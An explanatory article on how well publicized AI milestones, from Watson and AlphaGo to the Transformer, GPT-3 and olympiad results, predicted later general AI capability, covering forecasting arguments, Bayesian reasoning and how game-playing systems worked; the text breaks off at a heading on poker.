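# How well announced AI milestones have predicted later progress in AI capability

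## Announced milestones and how to score them

An announced milestone is a result that a laboratory or research group publicized as a notable advance when it appeared. Since 2011, artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories have announced many of them, including victories over human champions at games, records on standard tests, new neural network designs, and increasingly large language models. Some predicted broad progress in what AI systems can do, others mattered only in their own field, and some led to no further progress.

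The attention a result gets at the time is a poor guide to how much later progress will build on it, as two examples show. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. More than 200 million people watched, according to Google DeepMind. After the third game, *Google's Go Computer Beats Top-Ranked Human* (Morris, 2016) called the result "a decisive step forward for artificial intelligence". AlphaGo itself could only play Go, though DeepMind used its methods in other work. Fifteen months after the match, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a new network design, and supported it mainly with record results in machine translation. The technology site TechSpot recalls that it got no keynotes or front pages. Two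 years later, Stanford University's annual survey, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (AI Index, 2019), mentioned the Transformer as a technology that translation companies were adopting, but did not include it in its list of milestones. Most leading general-purpose AI models now use the Transformer design, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

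### Terms

Nearly all the systems in question are neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that pass numbers to one another through connections of varying strength. During training, an algorithm sets those strengths by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring the errors and adjusting the connections slightly to reduce them. The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. The larger of the two main Transformers that Vaswani and colleagues trained had 213 million.

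Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, training data and training compute. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so researchers estimate it from the hardware. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied eight chips by 3.5 days of running time and by an estimated sustained speed of 9.5 trillion operations a second per chip, which gives 2.3 × 10^19 operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation with a database of more than 3,500 models, calls models "large-scale" only if their training compute is above 10^23 operations, over four thousand times as much. Its "confident" estimates should be right within a factor of 3, and its "speculative" ones only within a factor of 30.

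A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. It is saturated when the best systems all score so high that it no longer separates them. Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data and inflate its score. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, adjusting it to do more of what earned a reward. In self-play, the system trains this way against copies of itself. A reasoning model is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to work at length on a problem before it answers.

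People use the word "general" in three ways. General capability is how well a single AI system performs across many unrelated tasks, including tasks nobody built it for. A general method is a technique that can be used to build many different systems, each of which may be narrow. A general system is one trained system that handles many different kinds of task. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) describes AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, as able to master any two-player game in which both sides see the whole position. That makes AlphaZero a general method, but each trained system was narrow, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game and the chess network could not play Go.

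In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) explained that it matters whether one system has all the skills, because having one program that handles language well and another that perceives images well does not show that anyone can combine them to do a job that needs both. Brundage arranged evaluation in levels, from single tasks, through abilities such as vision, to general intelligence, and noted the common view that progress had been fast in the sub-fields of AI and slower on integrated systems.

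The boundary is still a matter of choice. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, a predictor of molecular structures, as general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt it to many problems in biology. Those problems are closely related, so it does not have general capability under the definition above.

### Kinds of milestone

Most announced milestones are one of six kinds. A benchmark record is a higher score than any earlier system's on a standard test. According to AI Index, the error rate of the best systems on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, fell from 28% in 2010 to under 3% in 2016, compared with about 5% for people. A game victory is measured against an opponent instead of a test. Games have clear winners, and a program can practise them almost without limit. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2, for example, played 180 years' worth of games against itself every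 day. A claim of human parity compares a system with people, so it depends heavily on which people and which material are used. Microsoft's parity claim in translation, for instance, covered only Chinese-to-English translation of news stories from one competition test set.

A new architecture gives others a network design they can reuse, and any scores are evidence for the design. A scaling result shows what happens when the model, data and compute grow while the design stays much the same. A physical or clinical demonstration applies a system to real objects or medical cases. In 2017, for example, a skin-cancer classifier trained on 129,450 images performed about as well as 21 dermatologists.

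The table gives the date each result first became public, which can differ from the date in other lists. AI Index puts the Atari result in 2015, when *Nature* published the version with 49 games, but DeepMind had posted a first paper in December 2013.

| Milestone | Date | Laboratory | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | February 2011 | IBM | Game victory |
| AlexNet wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest | Autumn 2012 | University of Toronto | Benchmark record |
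| Atari DQN plays video games from the screen image | December 2013; 49 games in February 2015 | DeepMind | Game victory |
| Generative adversarial networks (GANs): two networks train against each other to produce images | June 2014 | Université de Montréal | New architecture |
| Neural Turing Machine: a network with a separate memory to read and write | October 2014 | DeepMind | New architecture |
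| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol at Go | March 2016 | DeepMind | Game victory |
| Speech recognition on recorded telephone calls | 2016–17 | Microsoft, IBM | Claim of human parity |
| Libratus and DeepStack beat professionals at two-player poker | Early 2017 | Carnegie Mellon University; University of Alberta | Game victory |
| Transformer | June 2017 | Google | New architecture |
| Capsule networks: an image network whose grouped units track an object's position and angle | October 2017 | Google | New architecture |
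| AlphaZero teaches itself chess, shogi and Go | December 2017 | DeepMind | Game victory |
| Reading: answering questions about a passage | January 2018 | Microsoft, Alibaba | Claim of human parity |
| Translation of news from Chinese to English | March 2018 | Microsoft | Claim of human parity |
| OpenAI Five beats amateur teams, then the world champions, at Dota 2 | June 2018; April 2019 | OpenAI | Game victory |
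| Robot hand turns a block, then handles a Rubik's cube | July 2018; October 2019 | OpenAI | Physical demonstration |
| BERT: one language model, adapted to many language tests | October 2018 | Google | Benchmark record |
| AlphaStar beats professionals at the strategy game StarCraft II | January 2019 | DeepMind | Game victory |
| GPT-2, a language model that writes coherent paragraphs | February 2019 | OpenAI | Result from scaling |
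| GPT-3, a language model that picks up tasks from a few examples | May 2020 | OpenAI | Result from scaling |
| AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins | November 2020 | DeepMind | Benchmark record |
| Gato: one network for games, image captions and a robot arm | May 2022 | DeepMind | Result from scaling |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | OpenAI | Result from scaling, released as a product |
| AlphaProof, with a companion system, reaches silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2024 | Google DeepMind | Claim of human parity |
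| o1, a reasoning model | September 2024 | OpenAI | Benchmark record |
| o3, a reasoning model | December 2024 | OpenAI | Benchmark record |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Claim of human parity |

A few of these labels are debatable. Gato was a small network for its time, but DeepMind scaled up the number of different tasks it handled. The olympiad results are test scores, but the laboratories announced them in terms of human medals, so they count as parity claims here. GANs are as much a training method as a design.

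### Three questions

The same three questions apply to every row. Did the result hold up when checked? Did the method spread to other tasks? Did general capability follow, and if so, how many years later?

Checking matters because a model's score depends partly on how it is tested. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) says scores vary with the benchmark version, the model's instructions, its computing budget for answering and the judge used to grade the answers. Changing any of these can change the same model's score. Independent evidence is also thin. Costa audited the public record on 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from one measurement programme, run by the evaluation organisation METR, and only six came from peer-reviewed publications. The 52 results share tasks and grading procedures, so an error in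 those would affect all of them. Costa chose the 62 systems as an audit sample, not a census, so the proportions may differ in the wider literature.

A method has spread when people use it to build different systems for different tasks. The original announcement can show early signs of this. Vaswani and colleagues also tried the Transformer on parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of English sentences, and with little adjustment it scored 92.7, compared with 93.3 for the best earlier parser. Brundage suggested that the amount of human tuning behind a result is another early sign, with less tuning indicating more progress. The Atari system impressed him because nobody had adjusted its settings for each game.

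The question about general capability is easy to answer badly because general capability rose steeply from the end of the 2010s, and so followed every milestone of that decade, whether or not the two were connected. A milestone deserves credit only if it can be linked to the later progress, for instance because later general systems use its method or because it revealed a trend that then continued. The number of years depends on which later system one counts to. GPT-3 came about three years after the Transformer paper, and ChatGPT almost five and a half. Results from 2026 are too recent to score, so they count here only as outcomes for earlier milestones.

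Milestones are scored using four categories. A signal is a milestone that should have moved a careful observer's forecast in the right direction. A false alarm is a milestone widely seen as a step towards general capability, though no such step followed. A missed signal drew little notice when it appeared but later proved central. A dead end is a line of work that later leading systems neither use nor build on. The categories can overlap. For example, a false alarm can leave behind a method that is useful in its own field for years.

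### Hindsight, selection and money

Anyone who calls a milestone a signal today is claiming that observers should have recognized it at the time, but with the benefit of knowing what happened next. Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wrote on the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's Seoul match that it "heralded the beginning" of the modern era in AI, and described a progression from AlphaGo through AlphaZero, AlphaFold 2 and AlphaProof to the olympiad gold of 2025. Some of these connections are stronger than others. AlphaProof reused AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search, together with a language model, while Hassabis writes only that the gold-medal system's approach was "inspired by AlphaGo". He leaves out AlphaStar and Gato, which the same laboratory also announced as major advances.

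Reports from the time, such as Morris's, partly solve this problem, because their writers could not know what came next. They also correct the opposite error of exaggerating how obscure a later success once was. The Transformer paper made no front pages, but specialists crowded around its presentation at a conference in December 2017. Vaswani and colleagues had already written that they planned to extend the design to images, audio and video.

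Selection is harder to correct because some criteria for including a model depend on what happened after its release. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model can be marked as notable in the database if it has more than 5,000 citations or is historically significant. Evidence of historical significance may come from textbooks or from citations in later notable models. The share of notable models that led to later progress is therefore partly determined by the selection rules. Other criteria, such as a state-of-the-art score or a high training cost, avoid this problem because they apply on the day of release. Epoch AI's example of an excluded model is a study of scaling in board games that drew few citations, used little compute and did not aim for a record. The database could miss an early sign of later progress that looked similar when it appeared.

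Lists made at the time are selective too. The AI Index's 2019 list covers only cases in which AI matched or beat human performance, so it includes three systems for diagnosing or grading disease from medical images and several game-playing systems, but neither the Transformer nor BERT. The AI Index warned readers that the achievements "say nothing about the ability of the systems to generalize to other tasks". It also noted that many measures of progress exist because existing systems can already partly solve the task, which leaves areas with no progress unmeasured.

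The most serious gap is the lack of a count of forgotten announcements. Suppose laboratories announced 400 breakthroughs in a decade and 20 of them led to wider progress. If a history of the field covered 15 of those 20, plus five famous disappointments, its readers would see a success rate of 75%, when the true rate was 5%. The 26 rows above have the same weakness. All are well known, 19 come from Google, DeepMind or OpenAI, and only one is a physical demonstration. They can be used to compare kinds of milestone, though there is very little evidence for some kinds, but not to work out what share of all announcements led to wider progress.

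Milestones can also help cause the progress they seem to predict. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and a spectacular result affects who gets that kind of money and what they spend it on. Hassabis says he concluded at the moment of AlphaGo's victory in Seoul that the technology was ready for scientific problems, and DeepMind then took on protein folding. AlphaFold 2 therefore followed partly because the win persuaded people to try. ChatGPT had a similar effect on a larger scale, as its popularity drew capital and staff across the industry into language models. This hardly matters to a forecaster, because a milestone that speeds up progress by attracting investment is still a useful signal, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether the method itself was a sign of later progress. Some apparent dead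 ends may also be promising lines of work that lost their funding.

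## Arguments over what one result can show

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what success at one task shows about general capability. Most of the disagreement is over how likely a given success would have been if general capability were still far away. Those who believe that narrow systems can reach almost any fixed target give each new success little weight. Others give certain successes a lot of weight because they think those successes would be very unlikely unless the method were going to keep improving.

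### The first-step fallacy

Press releases and news reports often describe an advance as a first step towards thinking machines. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticized AI research from the 1960s onwards, called this the "first-step fallacy", a term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Calling an advance a first step presupposes that continuing along the same path will reach the goal. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the mistake to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree made progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey's gain in height is real and measurable, but trees stop far short of the moon. Hubert Dreyfus thought AI had a similar limit, and that the obstacle was common sense.

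In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, applies the argument to the era of neural networks. She lists four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts, starting with the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples include descriptions of Deep Blue (the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997), Watson and GPT-3 as steps along that continuum.

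The second fallacy Mitchell describes explains why people make the mistake. Machines can often easily do tasks that people find hard, such as chess, but struggle to walk down a crowded pavement or follow a conversation. A task's difficulty for people is therefore a poor guide to how much general capability a machine needs to do it. DeepMind's researchers described Go as one of the most challenging domains. Mitchell, following the psychologist Gary Marcus, replies that charades is far harder for AI because it takes acting, language and a grasp of what other people are thinking.

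Benchmark names add to the confusion. A test with "reading comprehension" in its title leads to headlines about computers reading better than people, even though the test covers only a limited version of reading. Some networks also score well by using shortcuts, statistical patterns in the questions that happen to point to the right answers.

History gives this view some support. Mitchell recalls a 1958 New York Times report that the US Navy expected the perceptron, a forerunner of today's neural networks, to one day walk, talk and be conscious. She also recalls confident forecasts of self-driving cars by 2020. These cases show that people often read too much into early successes, but not that narrow work never leads further. The monkey comparison assumes the point in dispute, because nobody knew in advance how far each line of AI research could go, in the way that everybody knows trees don't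 reach the moon.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that success at a task might not lead to further progress. He distinguished skill, meaning how well a system does a particular task, from intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. Developers can raise a system's skill by building in their own knowledge of the task or by giving it more training data, but neither necessarily makes the system better at learning something else.

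Chollet imagines a program that plays a video game using a large lookup table. Each entry stores a situation from the game and a good action to take in it. In a new situation, the program uses the action stored for the most similar old one. This program can hardly generalize, but developers can run the game as often as they like, so they can keep filling the table until the program plays at any level they want. Chollet saw OpenAI Five as a modern example. It trained on 45,000 years of play and handled only 16 of its game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it.

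Chollet accepts that some single results would be informative. To produce one, he built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of input and output grids, and the solver must work out the rule and draw the output for a new input. He kept 200 puzzles private so that neither a system nor its developers could prepare for them. He suggested that a human-level solver could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations, though he called this claim highly speculative.

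Critics doubt that the definition covers everything people mean by intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built around one class of abstraction puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it.

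A more practical difficulty for forecasting is that a system skilled at thousands of tasks would look much like a generally capable one to anyone using it, however inefficiently it had learned. Chollet and the advocates of scaling disagree mainly about whether developers can produce such a system by training it on one body of data broad enough to cover most of what people do.

### Methods that improve with compute

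*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) focuses on the method behind a system rather than the system itself, which is Chollet's focus. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation work best in the end, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers usually try to build their own knowledge of a subject into their systems. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a simpler method that relies on search or learning does better. Sutton's examples come from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, statistical methods beat systems that incorporated knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

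A forecaster can therefore learn little from a record score without knowing how the researchers got it, because the approach that will eventually lose often leads in the short run. The forecaster needs to know whether the same method would do better with ten times the compute. In a related proposal in 2015, Brundage suggested that researchers report several "states of the art", each with the hardware, data and human input used to achieve it.

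Sutton cites only cases in which computation won and doesn't count general methods that had plenty of compute and still disappointed. Histories of breakthroughs generally have this selection problem. Better algorithms matter too. Brundage cites an analysis of several fields in which they contributed 50% to 100% as much improvement as faster hardware. A method can also scale well without leading to general capability. Deep Blue's search improved with computing power, consistent with Sutton's lesson, but the program played only chess.

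Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, made a bolder claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay responding to GPT-3. Under the "strong scaling hypothesis", once researchers have a network design that can grow, they can simply train ever larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way for the network to do well on varied data. Gwern attributes a weaker version to DeepMind, in which each part of a general system can scale but researchers must first invent the parts one by one.

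The argument rests on how much a system must know to predict text well. Gwern measures prediction error in bits per character, where zero means perfect prediction, and gives rough figures for illustration:

- A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits.
- Learning how common each letter is brings the error down to about 5, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4.
- At about 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense.
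- People manage about 0.7.

Later gains in text prediction are small but need more knowledge. A model that always chooses the right pronoun for a person beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character. To make the remaining gains, a model would have to predict what happens to ice cream in a freezer, or which character in a story knows a secret. Supporters of scaling can use this to answer the first-step objection. Unlike chess, which contains no other tasks, written text contains examples of most of the things people do with language, so getting better at predicting it could mean getting better at many tasks at once.

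Gwern also gave reasons for doubt: the method might need more text than exists, or impossibly large models, or a network might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. Settling these doubts required training a much larger model rather than relying on theory. Gwern had suspected that the gains from size would be fading by 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 had 175 billion, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and the gains were still on trend. Gwern admitted, though, that nobody had predicted in numbers when GPT-3's new abilities would appear. People could use the curve to forecast the next model's prediction error, but they could only guess what it would be able to do.

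### How much a result should change a forecast

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, puts these disagreements into one form. It gives the estimate that an observer should hold after seeing a result:

P(near | result) = P(near) × P(result | near) ÷ [P(near) × P(result | near) + P(not near) × P(result | not near)]

Here "near" is the claim that broad progress in general capability is close, and P(result | near) is the chance of the result if that claim is true. Suppose an observer starts with an estimate of 30%, and that the result would occur 90% of the time if general progress is near and 60% of the time if it isn't. The top of the fraction is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 and the bottom is 0.27 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.69, so the new estimate is 0.27 ÷ 0.69, or 39%. If the result would occur only 10% of the time when general progress isn't near, the bottom falls to 0.34 and the estimate rises to 79%,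 so a milestone is stronger evidence when it would be unlikely without general progress being near.

The numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare different situations. All the rows below start from 30%.

| Chance of the result if general progress is near | Chance if it is not | Estimate if the result occurs | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
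| 90% | 10% | 79% | 5% |
| 30% | 3% | 81% | 24% |

In the second row, the estimate changes more if the expected result fails to appear than if it appears. The last row shows that a result that was unlikely in both cases can still be a strong signal if it was ten times more likely in one than in the other.

The rule also explains why observers easily misjudge machines. As Chollet points out, nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn. The chance of strong play without that ability is close to zero for a person but high for a machine whose engineers have written a chess search program. The psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell expected in 1973 that chess would demand planning, learning and other broad abilities, but Deep Blue's victory in 1997 showed that it didn't.

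Changing one's mind about a task after a machine has mastered it often looks like moving the goalposts. *A very short history of some times we solved AI* (Togelius, 2020) satirized repeated announcements that true intelligence had arrived, starting with the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a famous treatise on logic. Its entries for GPT-2 and GPT-3 are identical. Togelius, who studies AI and games, doesn't see the moving goalposts as a real problem, because each success shows whether the task needed intelligence at all. In terms of Bayes' rule, observers are correcting their estimate of how likely the result would be if general progress weren't near. But critics can always make this correction afterwards, and so never have to change their forecast. Gwern therefore challenged sceptics to name in advance the task or the number that would convince them.

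A milestone is weaker evidence of general progress when it is singled out only after it has been achieved. Suppose laboratories are working on 20 hard tasks, and each has an independent 10% chance of being solved this year even if general progress is far away. The chance that at least one is solved is then 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. An observer who saw a 30% chance that general progress was near could raise that estimate to 33% at most on learning that at least one task had been solved. If the observer had named one task beforehand and it was solved, the estimate could rise as high as 81%.

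The other error is to treat related results as separate evidence. Three independent results, each 1.5 times as likely if general progress is near than if it is not, would raise the estimated chance that it is near from 30% to 59%. But if three game victories all come from self-play with unlimited practice, the second and third were likely once the first had shown that the method worked, so they add much less evidence.

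### What each argument predicts

The arguments give different answers about which milestones should have changed a forecast, and later events can count against each of them.

| Argument | Results that should raise a forecast | Results that should not | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, following Dreyfus | Common sense in unfamiliar situations | Game victories; parity claims on reading tests | A narrow line of work that grows into general capability without a separate solution to common sense |
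| Chollet | Success at new kinds of task after little practice | Skill at a fixed task with unlimited practice | A system with skills bought by data that goes on to learn unfamiliar tasks from a few examples |
| Sutton | General methods that improve with compute, such as AlphaZero's self-play and the Transformer | Designs with built-in human ideas about objects and space, such as capsule networks | Hand-built designs that keep their lead as compute grows |
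| Gwern | Steady gains over many model sizes, with abilities nobody trained for, as with GPT-3 | Single records by specialized designs | Gains that fade with size, or larger models with no new abilities |

OpenAI Five shows how the same milestone can support two opposite readings. Chollet argues that its defeats by ordinary players show the system had learned very little that would transfer. Gwern counts it as evidence for scaling, because a simple reinforcement learning method that many researchers expected to fail worked once OpenAI gave it enough compute. Both can be right, because the trained system could be a dead end while its method spread to other systems. The system and the method therefore need separate scores.

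These arguments can be tested as predictions only against later results. Sutton wrote in March 2019, after AlphaGo and the Transformer, so the growth of language models is a much better test of the bitter lesson than Go is. Chollet's paper came out six months before GPT-3. Gwern wrote just after GPT-3, and Mitchell a year later, before ChatGPT.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Sceptical forecasts have fared badly since 2021, but the sceptics' warnings about individual tests have held up better. Mitchell named conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder than expected, and ChatGPT appeared about a year and a half later. She also thought the cycle of AI booms and "winters", when funding dries up, would probably continue, but no winter has followed. Her point about game victories and benchmark names doesn't depend on either forecast.

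A critic of scaling made a more specific prediction in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The critic forecast that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, that they would remain weak at abstract reasoning, and that little would come of what reasoning they had. The olympiad gold medals of 2025 contradict this, but they don't fully vindicate scaling alone, because reinforcement learning contributed to reasoning models alongside size.

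Gwern asked in 2020 whether laboratories would soon be discussing models 100 times the size, trained on text, video and other data and combined with reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks. A note added to the essay in October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes." In a 2022 follow-up, Gwern complained that critics who once doubted scaling now dismissed it as obvious engineering. Sutton's position is harder to classify. According to an unsigned online entry, You On AI Field Guide's *The Bitter Lesson*, he still thinks current systems fall short of his goal of agents that make discoveries as people do. The same entry reports an objection from historians that scaled systems absorbed human knowledge more than they defeated it.

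In January 2025, soon after OpenAI's o3 did well on the first version of ARC, Chollet wrote in a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison that passing it showed "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve unfamiliar problems beyond memorized skill. He added that passing gave little indication of how close a system was to human intelligence. His 2019 paper had made a stronger claim, that a human-level ARC solver would have a range of uses close to that of human thought. ARC was better at signaling that AI had changed than at predicting how far the change would go.

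His view of scaling has changed less. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards general AI by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated the charge in October 2026 in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining, the initial training on huge collections of data, had "plateaued on true generalization". He expects progress to come from systems that adapt to new problems as they encounter them, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*.

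The latest version of Chollet's test, ARC-AGI-3, puts AI agents in simple settings that they have to find their way through. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By his standard, the line of work he called a setback has produced a system that can handle much of what it has not seen before.

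## Game victories

Games attracted reinforcement learning researchers in the 2010s because they meet three conditions that most real tasks don't. Their rules are exact, so a program can determine which moves are legal and what each one does. They are easy to simulate, so a computer can play millions of games against itself, and losing does no harm. The reward is clear, since every game ends in a win, a loss or a score. A system can therefore make as much training data as its hardware allows and grade it without human help. How far a winning method later spread depended largely on whether researchers could recreate these conditions elsewhere.

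### Atari

DeepMind's DQN, short for deep Q-network, learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The network took in the last four screen images and put out one number for each joystick action, an estimate of the future score if the player took that action and then played well. Training pushed each estimate towards a target:

target = points just earned + 0.99 × the highest estimate for the next screen

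If an action earned 1 point and the best estimate for the next screen was 10, the target was 10.9. DeepMind also stored past play and trained on random samples of it, because consecutive screens are so alike that training on them in order was unstable.

The 2013 paper covered seven games, and DQN beat an expert human player on three of them. In the 2015 version, it reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. It scored almost nothing on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which requires a long series of correct moves before the player earns any points. DeepMind trained a new network for each game, and the resulting players could be narrow. In 2017, researchers at the company Vicarious found that a similar agent that had mastered the bat-and-ball game *Breakout* played badly when they moved the bat slightly higher on the screen.

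By early 2016, according to Brundage, the average Atari score across games was about six times the human level, up from roughly human level around 2014 and 2015. Atari also became a standard test for new ideas, including some later used in chat models.

### How AlphaGo worked

Go has about 10^172 possible positions, and no simple count of stones shows who is winning. AlphaGo dealt with this in four steps.

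1. **Imitation.** DeepMind trained a "policy network" on 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online Go server. The network learned to predict the move the human had made, and was right 57% of the time.
2. **Self-play.** A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from won games more likely. The result beat the original network in more than 80% of games.
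3. **A value network.** A separate network learned to look at a position and estimate who would win. DeepMind trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. When it had used many positions from the same game, the network memorized the outcomes of games instead of learning to judge positions.
4. **Tree search.** During a match, AlphaGo ran thousands of simulated continuations from the current position and then played the move it had simulated most often.

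The search had to divide its time between moves that already looked good and moves it had barely tried. At each step it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result of the simulations that have used the move, P is the policy network's probability for it, N is the number of simulations so far from that position, n is the number of those that chose the move, and c sets how much to explore. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. A move with Q = 0.55, P = 0.4 and 80 simulations scores 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.60. A move with Q = 0.50, P = 0.2 and 15 simulations scores 0.50 + 0.125 = 0.625, so the next simulation tries the second move. When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a very fast playout to the end of the game.

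AlphaGo's search took P, its initial probability for each move, from the network trained to imitate human players, although the network trained further by self-play was the stronger player. DeepMind found that the search worked better with the imitation network, probably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none in October 2015, and Lee Sedol five months later. Lee won the fourth game. Hassabis told reporters the loss would help his team find the program's weaknesses, according to Fortune (2016).

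### How surprising was it?

Fortune also reported that experts had not expected a program to beat a professional for at least another decade. Brundage examined this claim in early 2016, between the win over Fan and the match with Lee, and knew of no careful survey of expert opinion. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, had said it would take ten years, but a year before the result Michael Bowling, who led a poker program that had essentially solved one form of poker, had told Brundage it would take five at most. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and forecast superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early. His forecast was this close partly by luck, because progress slowed after 2011 and the same calculation in early 2015 would probably have given a later date.

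Brundage thought the result was impressive but gave it less weight because of the hardware, data and effort behind it. The largest version of AlphaGo used 280 graphics processors (GPUs) and 1,920 ordinary processors, far more than any earlier Go program. In DeepMind's own tests, extra hardware alone raised the program from amateur to professional strength. Nobody had run rival programs on a comparable cluster, so it was unclear how much of the improvement came from better algorithms. The team had 15 to 20 people, some of them experts in Go, and had built some knowledge of the game into the search by hand. Other programs were also improving quickly with neural networks, and Facebook's had gained two or three amateur grades in a few months.

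Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued that AlphaGo contained very little innovation "and yet it broke trends on Go performance", in a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*. If a few extra ideas could cause a jump in Go, they might cause one in general capability too, and a smooth history of inventions would give no warning. The same page records two reasons for doubt. DeepMind published only its finished program, so outsiders couldn't see whether its internal attempts had improved smoothly. The economist Robin Hanson regards Go as a single narrow technology, unlike a city or a country, which has to do well at many tasks, and a jump in one skill is much easier than a jump in many at once.

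Both readings of the Go result can be right, because Brundage was asking how much the ideas had advanced and Yudkowsky was asking how fast performance had improved. Brundage's more useful observation about general capability was that the field was demonstrating "general approaches for building narrow systems", and that general systems had "yet to have [their] Atari/AlphaGo moment". He did think the result showed that deep reinforcement learning would keep improving with more hardware and data. He also asked whether anyone should be surprised if Google soon announced a personal assistant with excellent language skills, trained on its huge datasets with the latest deep learning techniques, and found the question hard to answer. Less than seven years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which fits much of that description.

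### Learning without human games

One of Brundage's doubts was whether AlphaGo could have managed without human games to imitate. AlphaGo Zero settled that in October 2017. It started from random play and used a single network with two outputs, a probability for each move and a predicted result. Tree search acted as the teacher. Because searching ahead picks better moves than the network does alone, training pushed the network towards the search's choices and towards the actual winners of its games. Leaving out a term that keeps the network's parameters small, the quantity it minimized was

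(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the final result (+1 or −1), v is the predicted result, π is the share of the search's simulations that went to each move, and p is the network's probability for that move. A better network made the search better, and the better search gave the network better examples to learn from.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. After a longer run, it beat a stronger 2017 version of AlphaGo by 89 games to 11. Katja Grace, who studies trends in AI, used the second score in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) to date superhuman play to 2017, more than 30 years after programs passed human beginners. She reasoned that if the older program could have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player at the time, AlphaGo Zero would beat him more than half the time.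 The match odds of about 8 to 1, multiplied by odds of 1 to 8 against Ke, give even odds. This calculation assumes that strength is a single number, so that a program that beats a strong player will also beat a weaker one, but later experiments found an exception.

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi in December 2017, using 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games. In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 28 and drew the rest. MuZero, which DeepMind described in November 2019, didn't need the rules for its search. It learned to predict the rewards and good moves that would follow each action, and planned with those predictions. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a record across 57 Atari games, though DeepMind still trained a separate network for each game.

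Other developers have used the method successfully. Facebook's ELF OpenGo, an open version of it, won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. KataGo, another open program, then cut the computation needed by several orders of magnitude.

### Poker

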